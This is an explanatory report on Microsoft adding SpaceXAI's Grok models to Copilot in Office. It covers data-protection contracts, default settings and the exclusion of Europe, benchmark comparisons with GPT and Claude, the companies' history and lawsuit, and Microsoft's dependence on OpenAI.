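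| Training of SpaceXAI's models | No, if data stays with Microsoft | No, according to Microsoft | Against the rules for subprocessors |

The better terms do not automatically extend to Copilot Studio, so a company with a Grok agent there should check which contract applies to it. Microsoft also notes that Grok in Copilot Studio lacks FedRAMP approval, which US federal agencies generally require of cloud services, and that the payment card security standard does not apply to it.

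### What the new contract leaves open

Customers benefit mainly because they can hold one familiar company to one contract. Shintaku confirmed that Microsoft's Product Terms, the DPA and its "Enterprise Data Protection" commitments all apply to Grok in Office. In its announcement, which Windows 11 Forum reposted as *Microsoft expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok*, Microsoft promised administrators "transparency and control" over the data that SpaceXAI's models process. But the announcement left out several details that a company's privacy officer would want.

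Microsoft hosts some versions of Grok on Azure, but it needed SpaceXAI as a subprocessor, which suggests that Grok in Office runs on SpaceXAI's own servers. Customers may be able to check this in Microsoft's list of subprocessors. An older edition (Microsoft, 2025) gave the processing locations of the companies whose technology Microsoft built into its services. If Microsoft has kept that format, the entry for SpaceXAI should name a country.

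**How long SpaceXAI keeps the data.** Microsoft stores each user's history of prompts and answers, and administrators can set how long it is kept. That setting does not show whether SpaceXAI keeps its own copy. In February, Microsoft promised that xAI would retain no data from Copilot Studio, but that promise was made under a different contract.

A supplier's status as a subprocessor does not guarantee the same terms for every model it makes. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Anthropic requires data retention for advanced models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The data it stores falls outside the DPA, even though Anthropic is a subprocessor for its other models. Microsoft keeps the advanced models behind a separate switch, which is off by default everywhere. Microsoft has announced no such exception for Grok,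 but it has not named the version of Grok in the preview.

**Whether SpaceXAI may train on the data.** Microsoft says subprocessors may use data only to provide the services it hired them for, so training Grok for SpaceXAI's own benefit would break that rule. However, those services can include troubleshooting and support for building product features, as well as answering users' requests. In February, Microsoft explicitly ruled out training on Copilot Studio data, but it did not repeat that promise for Office in September. A cautious customer could ask Microsoft for the same promise in writing.

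Grok is also still in preview, so companies should check whether their contract with Microsoft treats preview features differently from finished ones.

### Default settings

Microsoft has been more cautious with Grok than with its other outside suppliers. It turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers on 7 January 2026, a month after the new setting for it appeared. OpenAI became a subprocessor in June, and on 9 July Microsoft added a setting that controlled whether Copilot could use OpenAI's own servers as well as Microsoft's. The setting was off at first, and customers had 15 days to object before Microsoft turned it on.

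| Supplier | Most commercial customers | EU, EFTA and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On since 7 January 2026 | Off, but due to go on from 9 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, on its own servers | On since 24 July 2026, if eligible | No separate default in Microsoft's July notice |
| SpaceXAI | Off | Unavailable during the preview |

Microsoft did not treat all customers alike in its notices, and some of the notices were hard to follow. In *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), Microsoft limits the automatic change to "eligible customers" in one passage but writes in the rollout schedule that it will happen "for your tenant". It does not define eligibility in the notice. Topedia Blog's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* (2026) told administrators to expect the change for all users unless they acted. Government customers were a clear exception.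 Berry reported that OpenAI's own servers were not available to them, and Microsoft had also excluded them from Claude.

On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), who runs Microsoft's Copilot business, wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA. By 14 November, Topedia Blog was warning administrators there that Microsoft would turn Claude on from 9 December unless they disabled it first. Constantin (2026) reported the same deadline for British customers in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

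In the December change, Microsoft will keep Claude off for companies that explicitly disabled it, but will turn it on for those that never changed the setting. Grok is also off by default, and Microsoft could change that default when the preview ends, though there is no sign that it plans to. A company that has decided against Grok is therefore safer if it explicitly disables it, where the admin centre allows that, than if it relies on the default.

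### Vetting, notice and the right to leave

Before an outside company can become a subprocessor, it must pass Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance program, which sets minimum requirements for security, privacy and compliance. It must also accept contractual duties that allow Microsoft to keep its promises to customers, and Microsoft continues to monitor it afterwards. These checks are sensible, but Microsoft does not appear to have published its assessment of SpaceXAI, so outsiders have to take the results on trust.

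Customers can make their own assessment, but they now have less time to do it. On 22 May 2026, Microsoft changed the DPA to shorten the notice it gives before a new AI subprocessor gets access to customer data. PPC Land reported that the minimum fell from six months to 30 days. Other subprocessors still require six months' notice. In exchange, customers can disable a new AI subprocessor until "at least 6 months after notice". Microsoft called the change a "clarification" in its summary.

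Microsoft did not say in its September announcement when it had given notice of SpaceXAI. If customer data could reach SpaceXAI from 12 September, a 30-day notice period would have required Microsoft to give notice by 13 August. The guaranteed right to disable SpaceXAI would then last until at least mid-February 2027.

The wording quoted by PPC Land sets "at least" six months as the period in which customers can block a supplier, so Microsoft can keep the option available for longer. PPC Land nevertheless concluded that the option expires after six months. Microsoft has already kept it for longer with Anthropic. According to Topedia Blog, administrators will still be able to disable Claude at any time after 9 December, eleven months after Microsoft first turned it on. However, customers do not appear to have a contractual right to that extra time.

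A customer that rejects a new subprocessor can also end its subscription to the affected service without penalty, if it gives written notice before the notice period ends. If the service is part of a suite, the customer has to give up the whole suite, which for many companies would include email, Teams and stored files. A customer that doesn't want Grok can instead leave the setting off. The right to end the subscription would matter more if Microsoft made a supplier's model essential to a feature and removed the setting.

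Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a data protection lawyer whom PPC Land quoted, saw the shorter notice as a warning to customers. Many companies review their suppliers once a year, but they now need someone to read Microsoft's notices, decide within 30 days whether to accept a new AI supplier, and know whether the business can work without it. The GDPR can also require a formal risk assessment, which may involve legal, purchasing and IT staff.

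American customers may have to sign up to hear about a change. Under the 2025 edition of the list, Microsoft automatically sent notices about subprocessors only to Microsoft 365 administrators in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Others had to sign up. If that is still the practice, customers who can use Grok do not get the notices automatically.

The change also weakened a concession Microsoft had made to a regulator. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse had objected, among other things, to Microsoft's poor notice of new subprocessors. Microsoft responded with a detailed list and six months' warning for most of them, and in November 2025 the commissioner concluded that organisations could use Microsoft 365 in compliance with the GDPR. Half a year later, Microsoft created the 30-day exception for AI.

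Microsoft's main assurance is that customers get the same security, compliance and data protection from a subprocessor as elsewhere in Copilot. Berry agreed that OpenAI's servers come under the same contract but judged that they changed Copilot's "risk profile", because another company's infrastructure could now handle requests. ChangePilot, a firm that helps companies keep up with changes to Microsoft 365, warned that Microsoft excludes those servers from several compliance commitments. Microsoft's July notice allows such exclusions, because it promises the usual protections "except as otherwise disclosed" in the technical documentation.

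These accounts are compatible, because Microsoft's contract still applies when data goes to the supplier, but some of the promises that customers associate with Microsoft's own cloud may not. The analysts' caution about Grok is reasonable, since Microsoft has published much less about SpaceXAI's role than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Why did Microsoft exclude Europe?

Microsoft gave no reason for keeping Grok from customers in the EU, the EFTA states and the UK. The two most likely explanations are limits on where data may go and the risk of trouble with regulators, but both are inferences.

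Data location may explain why Microsoft does not offer Grok in some places. Under the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft commits to storing and processing European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. The commitment goes further than the law requires, according to Lamanna, and eligible customers get it in their contract at no extra cost. Grok cannot meet it if SpaceXAI processes requests only in the United States. In a notice reproduced by PupuWeb, Microsoft said it had automatically disabled Anthropic for EU and UK tenants because Claude was outside the boundary. The places where Microsoft kept Claude off by default are also the places where it does not offer Grok.

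But Microsoft only turned Claude off by default in Europe. Administrators there could turn it on if they accepted that the data would leave the region, and Microsoft could have offered them the same choice with Grok. The boundary allows such choices. Microsoft's *Optional service capabilities that transfer Customer Data or pseudonymized personal data* lists features that move data out of Europe when an administrator permits them.

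Since April 2026, one exception has allowed Microsoft to send Copilot requests to the US, Canada or Australia when European data centres are short of capacity, unless the customer opts out. Proton (2026), which sells rival email and storage services, called this an "asterisk" on Microsoft's promise to Europe. TechRadar advised that customers who keep the option on may need a new GDPR risk assessment.

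The British exclusion is even harder to explain by data location, because the UK is outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft did promise British customers the option of in-country processing by the end of 2025, but Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026) lists the same commitment for Australia, India and Japan, which Microsoft did not name in Grok's exclusion. Microsoft is also about to turn Claude on by default in the UK, although Anthropic processes the data in the US.

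Regulatory risk could explain why Microsoft treated Grok more strictly. Authorities in the EU and the UK were already investigating Grok over sexual images, and Microsoft may have wanted to wait for a clearer outcome before adding the model to its main office product there. That would explain why European administrators have no switch at all, but it explains less well why the restriction covers Switzerland, which is in neither the EU nor the UK. Switzerland is in the EU Data Boundary, so Microsoft may have been concerned about both the investigations and the boundary, or it may have reused its list of countries for Claude.

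A more ordinary explanation is that Microsoft had not finished its checks. When it limited Grok in Copilot Studio to American customers in February, it said that "readiness evaluations" were under way for other regions. It did not report the results in September. That would fit a preview that started in the United States, but it would still be unclear what Microsoft was checking for.

Data location is probably part of the reason Microsoft has not yet offered Grok in Europe, but not all of it. If Microsoft wants Grok inside the EU Data Boundary before offering it there, European customers could have a long wait. Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025 and expected to bring it inside the boundary only by the end of 2026.

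## How well does Grok do office work?

In August 2026, Grok was close to the best models at office work. Newer Claude models have since scored well above it in independent tests, and GPT does better on long documents. No result supports Musk's prediction that his spreadsheets and presentations would be "10 times better" with Grok. All of these tests ran Grok outside Copilot, and it may perform differently inside Copilot.

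### What would "10 times better" mean?

Mullick reported that Musk called the improvement AI-powered, but Musk did not say how he would measure it. He seems to have been comparing his work using Grok to his work without it. Copilot customers already have GPT and often Claude, so they need to know whether Grok is better than those models.

If Musk meant speed, a job that takes a rival an hour should take Grok six minutes. If he meant accuracy, Grok should make one error for every ten a rival makes. If he meant that people would prefer the results, they should choose Grok's version ten times for each time they choose the rival's.

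Many AI tests measure preference with Elo, a rating system from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

When two sides have equal Elo ratings, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger side's chance to about 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. If "10 times better" is a claim about preference, it means a lead of 400 Elo points.

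### Documents, slides and other professional work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs two benchmarks that resemble work in Office. *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes the company's own test, which has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects with thousands of source files. The model must produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Artificial Analysis checks each one against a list of requirements, compares its analysis and presentation with those of another model's work, and combines the results into one Elo rating. It keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

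The other benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. It rates models by comparing their work blind, two models at a time. The previous version used 220 public tasks, according to the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru. An early version used an AI model as the judge, so the ratings may not match what office workers would prefer.

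The table also includes GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents. The Grok scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, as of December 2026. They are for the model's highest effort setting, where it reasons longest before answering.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Leading Claude model | Leading GPT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, early December | 1,538 | 1,811 (Sonnet 5.5) | Outside the top 15, which ends at 1,653 |
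| GDPval-AA v2.1, late November | 1,661 | 1,866 (Opus 5.5) | Outside the top 15, which ends at 1,730 |
| GDP.pdf, rivals' scores from September | 17.2% | 26.2% (Fable 5.1) | 33.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Grok 4.6 is 205 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, which implies that a judge would prefer Grok's work about 24% of the time. The gap on AA-Briefcase is wider, at 273 points, but it does not convert directly into a win rate because the rating includes the checklist.

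Grok ranked much higher a month before it came to Office. On 12 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Grok 4.6 behind only Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA and level with Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase. Grok has fallen behind mainly because its rivals have released new models. Of the top 15 entries on each leaderboard, 14 are for models released after Grok 4.6. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which led Grok on AA-Briefcase by 143 points in the summer and 115 in December. Artificial Analysis revised the test in between, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

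SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.7, which Musk predicted in August would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Claude Opus 5, which was already available in August, is now 15th on both leaderboards, and Grok 4.7 appears on neither. Grok 4.7 has therefore not passed Claude Opus 5 on either test, unless Artificial Analysis had not yet tested it.

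The company's own results are more favourable. Deutscher reported that Grok 4.7 easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of legal tasks and on EEBench, a chip design test, though GPT-6 Astra beat Grok on the chip design test. Cursor, the coding company that SpaceXAI bought, promotes the model for documents, spreadsheets and presentations in *Grok 4.7 の紹介* ("Introducing Grok 4.7"). Developers choose which of their results to publicise, so these claims need outside confirmation.

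Grok won one large outside comparison in July. Snorkel AI, which produces datasets for training and testing models, tested the models on about 2,000 tasks written by professionals, who also produced real documents, spreadsheets and presentations for the tasks. Grok 4.5 passed 29%, GPT-5.5 22% and Claude Opus 4.8 21%. Grok's lead was largest in education and also substantial in legal work, while GPT led in construction and Claude led on financial managers' tasks.

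With that many tasks, chance is unlikely to explain a seven-point lead. But some of the lead may be due to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it. At SpaceXAI's request, Grok ran in the company's own harness, Grok Build, while the other two models ran in a different one. All three models are also now at least one generation old.

### Spreadsheets, long documents and facts

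The closest test to an analyst's work in Excel is AA-AnalystAgent, in which a model answers quantitative questions using spreadsheets and documents. Grok 4.6 scored 41.3% at its second-highest effort setting. That score doesn't show whether GPT or Claude would do better, but it is low enough that an analyst should check Grok's figures before using them.

GDP.pdf, created by the data company Surge AI, is a stricter test of reading. It covers 100 documents with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every requirement the experts set, so missing one footnote can fail a mostly correct answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the GPT and Claude scores on 4 September. GPT-6 Astra passed almost twice as many tasks as Grok 4.6 but still failed two-thirds of all tasks.

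Factual errors are harder for a user to notice than a missing chart. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.6 answered 46% of questions correctly. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it held back on 60% instead of giving a wrong answer (its "non-hallucination rate"). In 100 questions, Grok would give about 46 right answers and about 21 wrong ones, and hold back on about 33.

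A newer version of Grok can hallucinate more than the one it replaces. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Grok 4.20, but was also more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. Grok 4.20 had the best non-hallucination rate of any model at the time. A company that relies on Grok to avoid guessing therefore has reason to test it again after each update.

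### Speed and cost

Grok 4.6 scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score from nine tests, and took an average of 13.9 minutes per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name took 19.2 minutes at its highest effort setting and 3.1 minutes at its lowest. Even at the lowest setting it scored 43, so it can outscore Grok in less than a quarter of the time.

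These averages include much more than office work. According to Raschka, an AI researcher who compares models, knowledge work counts for only a quarter of the index, and coding, science and general tests count for a quarter each.

Grok looks faster in a comparison limited to office work. In August, it used about 53 turns per AA-Briefcase task, where a turn is one step in the exchange between a model and its tools. Claude Opus 5 used about 103 turns and four times as much input. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude took 36.2 minutes per task at that setting. If Grok's turns were equally quick, it would take about half as long, a useful saving but far short of tenfold.

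Grok comes closest to a factor of ten on price. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Grok costs a fifth as much for input and about an eighth as much for output, but it also uses more tokens. With both models at their highest effort settings, Grok cost an average of $4.68 per index task, 25% less than GPT-6 Astra's $6.24.

Even that advantage may disappear at GPT-6 Astra's lowest setting. At that setting, Astra produced 10.3 million output tokens over the whole index, which would cost about $515 at list price, compared with about $479 for Grok's 79.9 million. These sums leave out input costs.

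Claude can cost more than either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost.

### Why results in Copilot may differ

No one, including Microsoft and SpaceXAI, appears to have published test results for Grok inside Copilot. The satisfaction figures Microsoft released in April covered Copilot as a whole and came out months before it offered Grok in Office.

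The published scores come from tests of Grok in the tester's own setup. On GDPval-AA, the model gets a command line and a web browser, so it can write a program that builds a workbook from scratch. In Copilot, it gets Microsoft's system prompt, parts of the user's files and a fixed set of editing actions. Those actions could help Grok by preventing badly formed spreadsheets, but they could also stop it from using a method that worked well in the test.

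A model's effort setting can matter as much as which company made it. On the previous version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 407 Elo points depending on its effort setting. A gap that size implies that the best setting would beat the worst slightly more than ten times for every loss. Microsoft does not appear to have published the setting it uses for Grok. Copilot may use less effort than the testers did, since few people want to wait half an hour for an answer in Excel.

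Copilot also chooses what the model can read. Grok 4.6 accepts about 750 pages at once and GPT-6 Astra about 1,500, but neither can use a page that Copilot leaves out. If Copilot leaves out the sheet with the exchange rates, for example, switching to a better model may not fix the analysis.

Differences like these could narrow the gap between Grok and its rivals, widen it or reverse it. The published results are still a reason to doubt that Grok will be much better than Claude or GPT in Copilot, but a company can't use them to determine which model will do its own work best.

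### How to read a company's own trial

A company could compare the models on its own work, but a small trial can easily mislead. In an invented example, a firm runs 200 spreadsheet tasks in Copilot with each of two models. Model A passes 160 tasks (80%) and model B passes 168 (84%).

Model B leads by 4 percentage points. To see how much of that could be chance, the firm can calculate a 95% margin of error for the difference:

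1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.075

The margin of error is about 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 3.5 points in model A's favour to 11.5 points in model B's. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that either model is better. The firm would need about 700 tasks per model to reduce the margin to 4 points.

If both models did the same 200 tasks, the firm can learn more by counting the tasks that only one of them passed. Suppose model B alone passed 10 and model A alone passed 2. B would lead by 4 points and the margin of error would shrink to about 3.4 points, so the lead would probably be real. If the counts were 30 and 22, the lead would still be 4 points, but the margin would be about 7 and the result would remain unclear.

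The same check applies to published scores. If each of the 100 documents in GDP.pdf counts as one task, Grok trails GPT-6 Astra by 16 points with a margin of error of about 12, so the gap is probably real. It trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 9 points with a margin of error of about 11, so that gap could be due to chance.

A tenfold cut in errors would be much easier to detect. Model A failed 40 of the 200 tasks, so a model with a tenth as many errors would fail 4. Even a trial of 50 tasks would probably reveal a difference that large.

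## How did Musk's AI company become a Microsoft supplier?

Grok reached Word, Excel and PowerPoint in stages over 16 months. Microsoft first sold it to software developers through its Azure cloud, then added it to GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio, and finally offered it to office workers. For much of that time, Musk was suing Microsoft, and his company was working on a project to replace software firms like Microsoft.

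### From Azure to Office

At its Build conference in Seattle on 19 May 2025, Microsoft announced that Azure would host Grok. Shanthi M's *Microsoft Taps Elon Musk-Led xAI’s Grok To Diversify AI Stack* reports that the offer covered Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini.

Musk appeared at the conference in a recorded conversation with Nadella. Days earlier, the Grok chatbot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* (2025) quoted Musk telling the audience that his models "aspire to truth with minimal error". He said there would always be some mistakes and promised that xAI would acknowledge them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Nadella live at the same event. Musk had been suing Altman and OpenAI since the previous year.

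Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the same month the chatbot made antisemitic posts, and Microsoft was slower to offer it. Microsoft planned to preview it with only a handful of Azure customers, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Later versions, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.6, reached the Azure catalogue.

Programmers were the next customers. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) made the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 generally available in GitHub Copilot. Companies had to opt in, while individual subscribers could enable it from the model menu.

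Microsoft then added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio on 19 February 2026, according to a notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2026). This brought Grok closer to ordinary office work, but only as a preview for American customers, who had to accept xAI's terms. Microsoft noted that the model produced only text.

By the summer of 2026, Microsoft had become much quicker to offer new versions of Grok, at least to programmers. Its subsidiary GitHub added Grok 4.5 to GitHub Copilot in July, and added Grok 4.6 on 14 August, two days after SpaceXAI released it (GitHub, 2026). GitHub said Grok 4.6 had done well in its internal tests, especially on long coding tasks, but gave no scores. The model was off by default for companies, as Grok would be in Office a month later, so each company's administrator decided whether to turn it on.

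### SpaceXAI's own add-ins for Office

Before Microsoft put Grok in Office, SpaceXAI published its own Grok add-ins, small programs that users install inside an Office application and that open in a panel beside the document. The PowerPoint add-in came out on 16 June 2026, according to Roboin's *xAI brings Grok to PowerPoint with support for slide creation* (2026), and Blockchain News reported that one for Word came soon after.

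The company announced the Excel add-in on 20 July, although Blockchain News had already listed an Excel version among the earlier releases. Users can select a range of cells and ask what changed and why. xAI's *Grok for Excel* (2026) says that the answers cite the cells they came from. The add-in can also write formulas, test scenarios and bring in recent emails or files from Google Drive or SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service. The PowerPoint version can search X and generate images, but reports on Grok in Copilot mention neither feature.

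SpaceXAI calls the add-ins free, but only installing them is free. According to its marketplace listing, the Excel add-in requires a paid SuperGrok, Heavy, Business or Enterprise plan. TechRadar's *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason* mentions the same requirement and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic already had Excel add-ins.

An analyst could therefore have two versions of Grok in the same workbook, one in SpaceXAI's panel and one in Copilot's, under different contracts.

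| | Grok add-in | Grok in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | SpaceXAI | Microsoft |
| What the customer pays for | A Grok plan | A Microsoft 365 Copilot licence |
| Who builds the assistant around the model | SpaceXAI | Microsoft |
| Who answers to the customer for the data | SpaceXAI, under its own terms | Microsoft, with SpaceXAI as its subprocessor |
| Regions | The Excel listing mentions no limit | Closed to the EU, EFTA and UK during the preview |

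Suppose a finance manager asks Grok to explain a payroll sheet, and the data later leaks from SpaceXAI's servers. Her employer could go to Microsoft if she used Copilot, but would have to pursue SpaceXAI under the terms of her Grok plan if she used the add-in. Offering the add-in through Microsoft's marketplace does not make SpaceXAI a Microsoft subprocessor for everything she does with it. The marketplace listing includes a warning that the add-in can read and change the document and send data over the internet.

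The provider setting for Grok controls which models Copilot may use, so leaving it off probably does not stop employees from installing the add-in. A company that wants to keep its files away from SpaceXAI also needs to check its add-in rules. This matters especially in Europe, where an administrator might assume that Grok cannot reach Excel.

On 24 July, SpaceXAI released a similar add-on for Google's Docs, Sheets and Slides, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok for Google Workspace* (2026), so it has not limited itself to Microsoft's applications either.

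### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a profit-making business. He later added Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, as a defendant.

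GeekWire reported that three claims went to trial. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting that breach. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and, according to Fortune (2026), to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. Other reports put the sum at $134 billion. The demand to undo the for-profit structure was a serious threat to Microsoft, which had invested in it.

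The trial was held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which welcomed the decision and said it remained committed to its work with OpenAI.

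Microsoft won without the jury deciding whether its conduct had been lawful. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that jurors found the main claims had been filed too late, so they did not need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Musk emphasized that the case had been decided on timing, and The Decoder (2026) reported that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There is no record of a ruling on an appeal, so the dispute may not be over.

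The two companies did business despite the lawsuit, and their deals began long before it was decided. Microsoft brought Grok to Copilot Studio about two months before the trial, and SpaceXAI released its PowerPoint add-in four weeks after the verdict. Microsoft announced Grok for Office in September. The dismissal may have made that announcement less awkward, but neither company has said that it influenced the decision.

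### Macrohard

Musk also planned to compete with Microsoft directly. On 22 August 2025 he announced Macrohard, a project whose name plays on Microsoft's. NDTV quoted him as calling the name "tongue-in-cheek" but the project "very real". He argued that because software companies like Microsoft do not manufacture hardware, AI could in principle simulate them entirely.

Even if AI agents could write a good replacement for Excel, business customers would still want support, security commitments and a supplier they can hold to a contract, which are much of what they buy from Microsoft. SpaceXAI benefits from Microsoft's standing in those areas when it supplies Grok through Copilot.

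Musk nevertheless gave the project a prominent place. In February, Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that Macrohard was one of four core areas in the reorganised xAI, alongside coding, video, and the Grok chatbot and voice product. In March, Musk presented it as a joint project with Tesla, his electric car company, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Unveils ‘Macrohard,’ an AI Built to Replace Software Companies* (2026).

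The fullest description of Macrohard is in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale. SpaceX says it is developing agents to imitate "digital workflows", from coding to management and entire business processes, and to create "a fully AI-operated software company". If that worked, a business might have Macrohard's agents produce a monthly sales report instead of paying for an analyst who uses Excel and Copilot.

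Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reported that, in mid-2026, SpaceX described Macrohard as being in the "very early stages". SpaceX and Tesla had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. Microsoft therefore had little reason to reject a useful model because of Macrohard, though it has more reason to watch what SpaceXAI learns about business customers.

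### What each side gains

SpaceXAI wants to sell to businesses and needs a way to reach them. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), SpaceX told investors that AI made up 93% of a $28.5 trillion market open to it, and that most of the AI share would come from business applications. Those are the company's own estimates of a possible market, and its sales are tiny in comparison.

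Grok brings in less than half of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. SiliconANGLE reported that the segment had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $1.6 billion from new agreements to provide cloud computing. The remaining $0.96 billion came from everything else in the segment, including Grok and advertising on X. The segment made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

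SpaceX has not published separate revenue for Grok subscriptions or developers' use of the model, according to theinnovationattorney, a newsletter that analysed the prospectus. It counted 6.3 million paying subscribers among the segment's 550 million monthly users, or about 1.1%.

Microsoft already sells Office to the customers SpaceXAI wants, so a company can try Grok in Copilot without vetting a new seller from scratch or giving staff another application. SpaceXAI also gains credibility when Microsoft puts Grok in the same menu as GPT and Claude, although offering it as a preview that is off by default is a limited endorsement.

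Grok gives Microsoft another model to sell and another AI supplier. According to the report on Grok 4, Microsoft was keen to become the company that hosts everyone's AI models. If a developer builds an application with Grok on Azure, Microsoft can earn money from the model and from the storage, databases and other cloud services the application uses.

How Microsoft earns money from Grok depends on the product. In GitHub Copilot, customers pay for Grok 4.6 by use, at SpaceXAI's list price. xAI's *Grok 4.6 in GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives that price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same as for Grok 4.7. A coding job that used 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would therefore cost the customer $4.30.

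In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft pays for the model out of a fixed licence fee, however much an employee uses it. A cheaper model that does the job well enough would raise Microsoft's profit in Office, while in GitHub Copilot most of the saving would go to the customer. This gives Microsoft a reason to want Grok in Office even if another model is better.

Neither company appears to have published the commercial terms for Grok in Copilot, including what Microsoft pays, whether it gets a discount from the list price, how long the agreement lasts and whether Microsoft has promised to buy a minimum amount. If SpaceXAI runs the model on its own servers, Microsoft would not earn hosting fees from it.

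### Grok Bot and its rivals' models

SpaceXAI also buys from its competitors. On 7 October 2026, less than four weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Musk said that Grok Bot would no longer rely only on his company's own models. The agent app would also use Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). Musk promised "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" but did not say which model would handle which tasks.

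Microsoft follows much the same multi-model strategy in Copilot. Musk accepted that another company's model would sometimes do better in his own product, which weakens the case for choosing Grok for every kind of office work. His choice of Claude Opus 5.5 fits the independent tests, in which that model was well ahead of Grok 4.6 on professional tasks. There is no sign that the change affects the Grok models Microsoft offers in Copilot.

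Anthropic was already one of SpaceX's largest customers. It pays $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's data centres until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX also uses Claude in Grok Bot and competes with Claude in Copilot's model picker, so its arrangement with Microsoft is not unusual by comparison.

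## Does adding Grok make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI?

Adding Grok makes Microsoft slightly less dependent on OpenAI for the quality of Copilot but hardly changes the rest of the relationship. Besides supplying models, OpenAI is a very large customer of Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft owns a large stake in it. Anthropic's models have done much more than Grok to give Copilot an alternative to OpenAI's.

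### Four kinds of dependence

If OpenAI's models fell behind and Microsoft had no other supplier, Copilot would fall behind too. Another company's model can reduce this risk if it is good enough to replace OpenAI's in everyday work.

Microsoft also needs the right to use OpenAI's models, which it has under a contract that runs through 2032. Adding Grok does not extend that contract, but it could leave Microsoft better prepared when the contract expires.

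Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a customer, since OpenAI rents computing power on Azure and pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. If an analyst in Chicago switches from GPT to Grok in Excel, OpenAI still needs as much Azure capacity to run ChatGPT. Microsoft can reduce this dependence only by selling more to other cloud customers or less to OpenAI.

The value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI depends on OpenAI's success. Offering Grok in Copilot does not change the size of that stake, and if Grok took a lot of business from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose money as a shareholder.

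Microsoft discloses several of these risks in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). It says its AI strategy "depends in part on strategic relationships with third parties", and that many of these partners compete with it and some are significant Azure customers. That description fits OpenAI best, but SpaceXAI is also a partner that competes with Microsoft.

### The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

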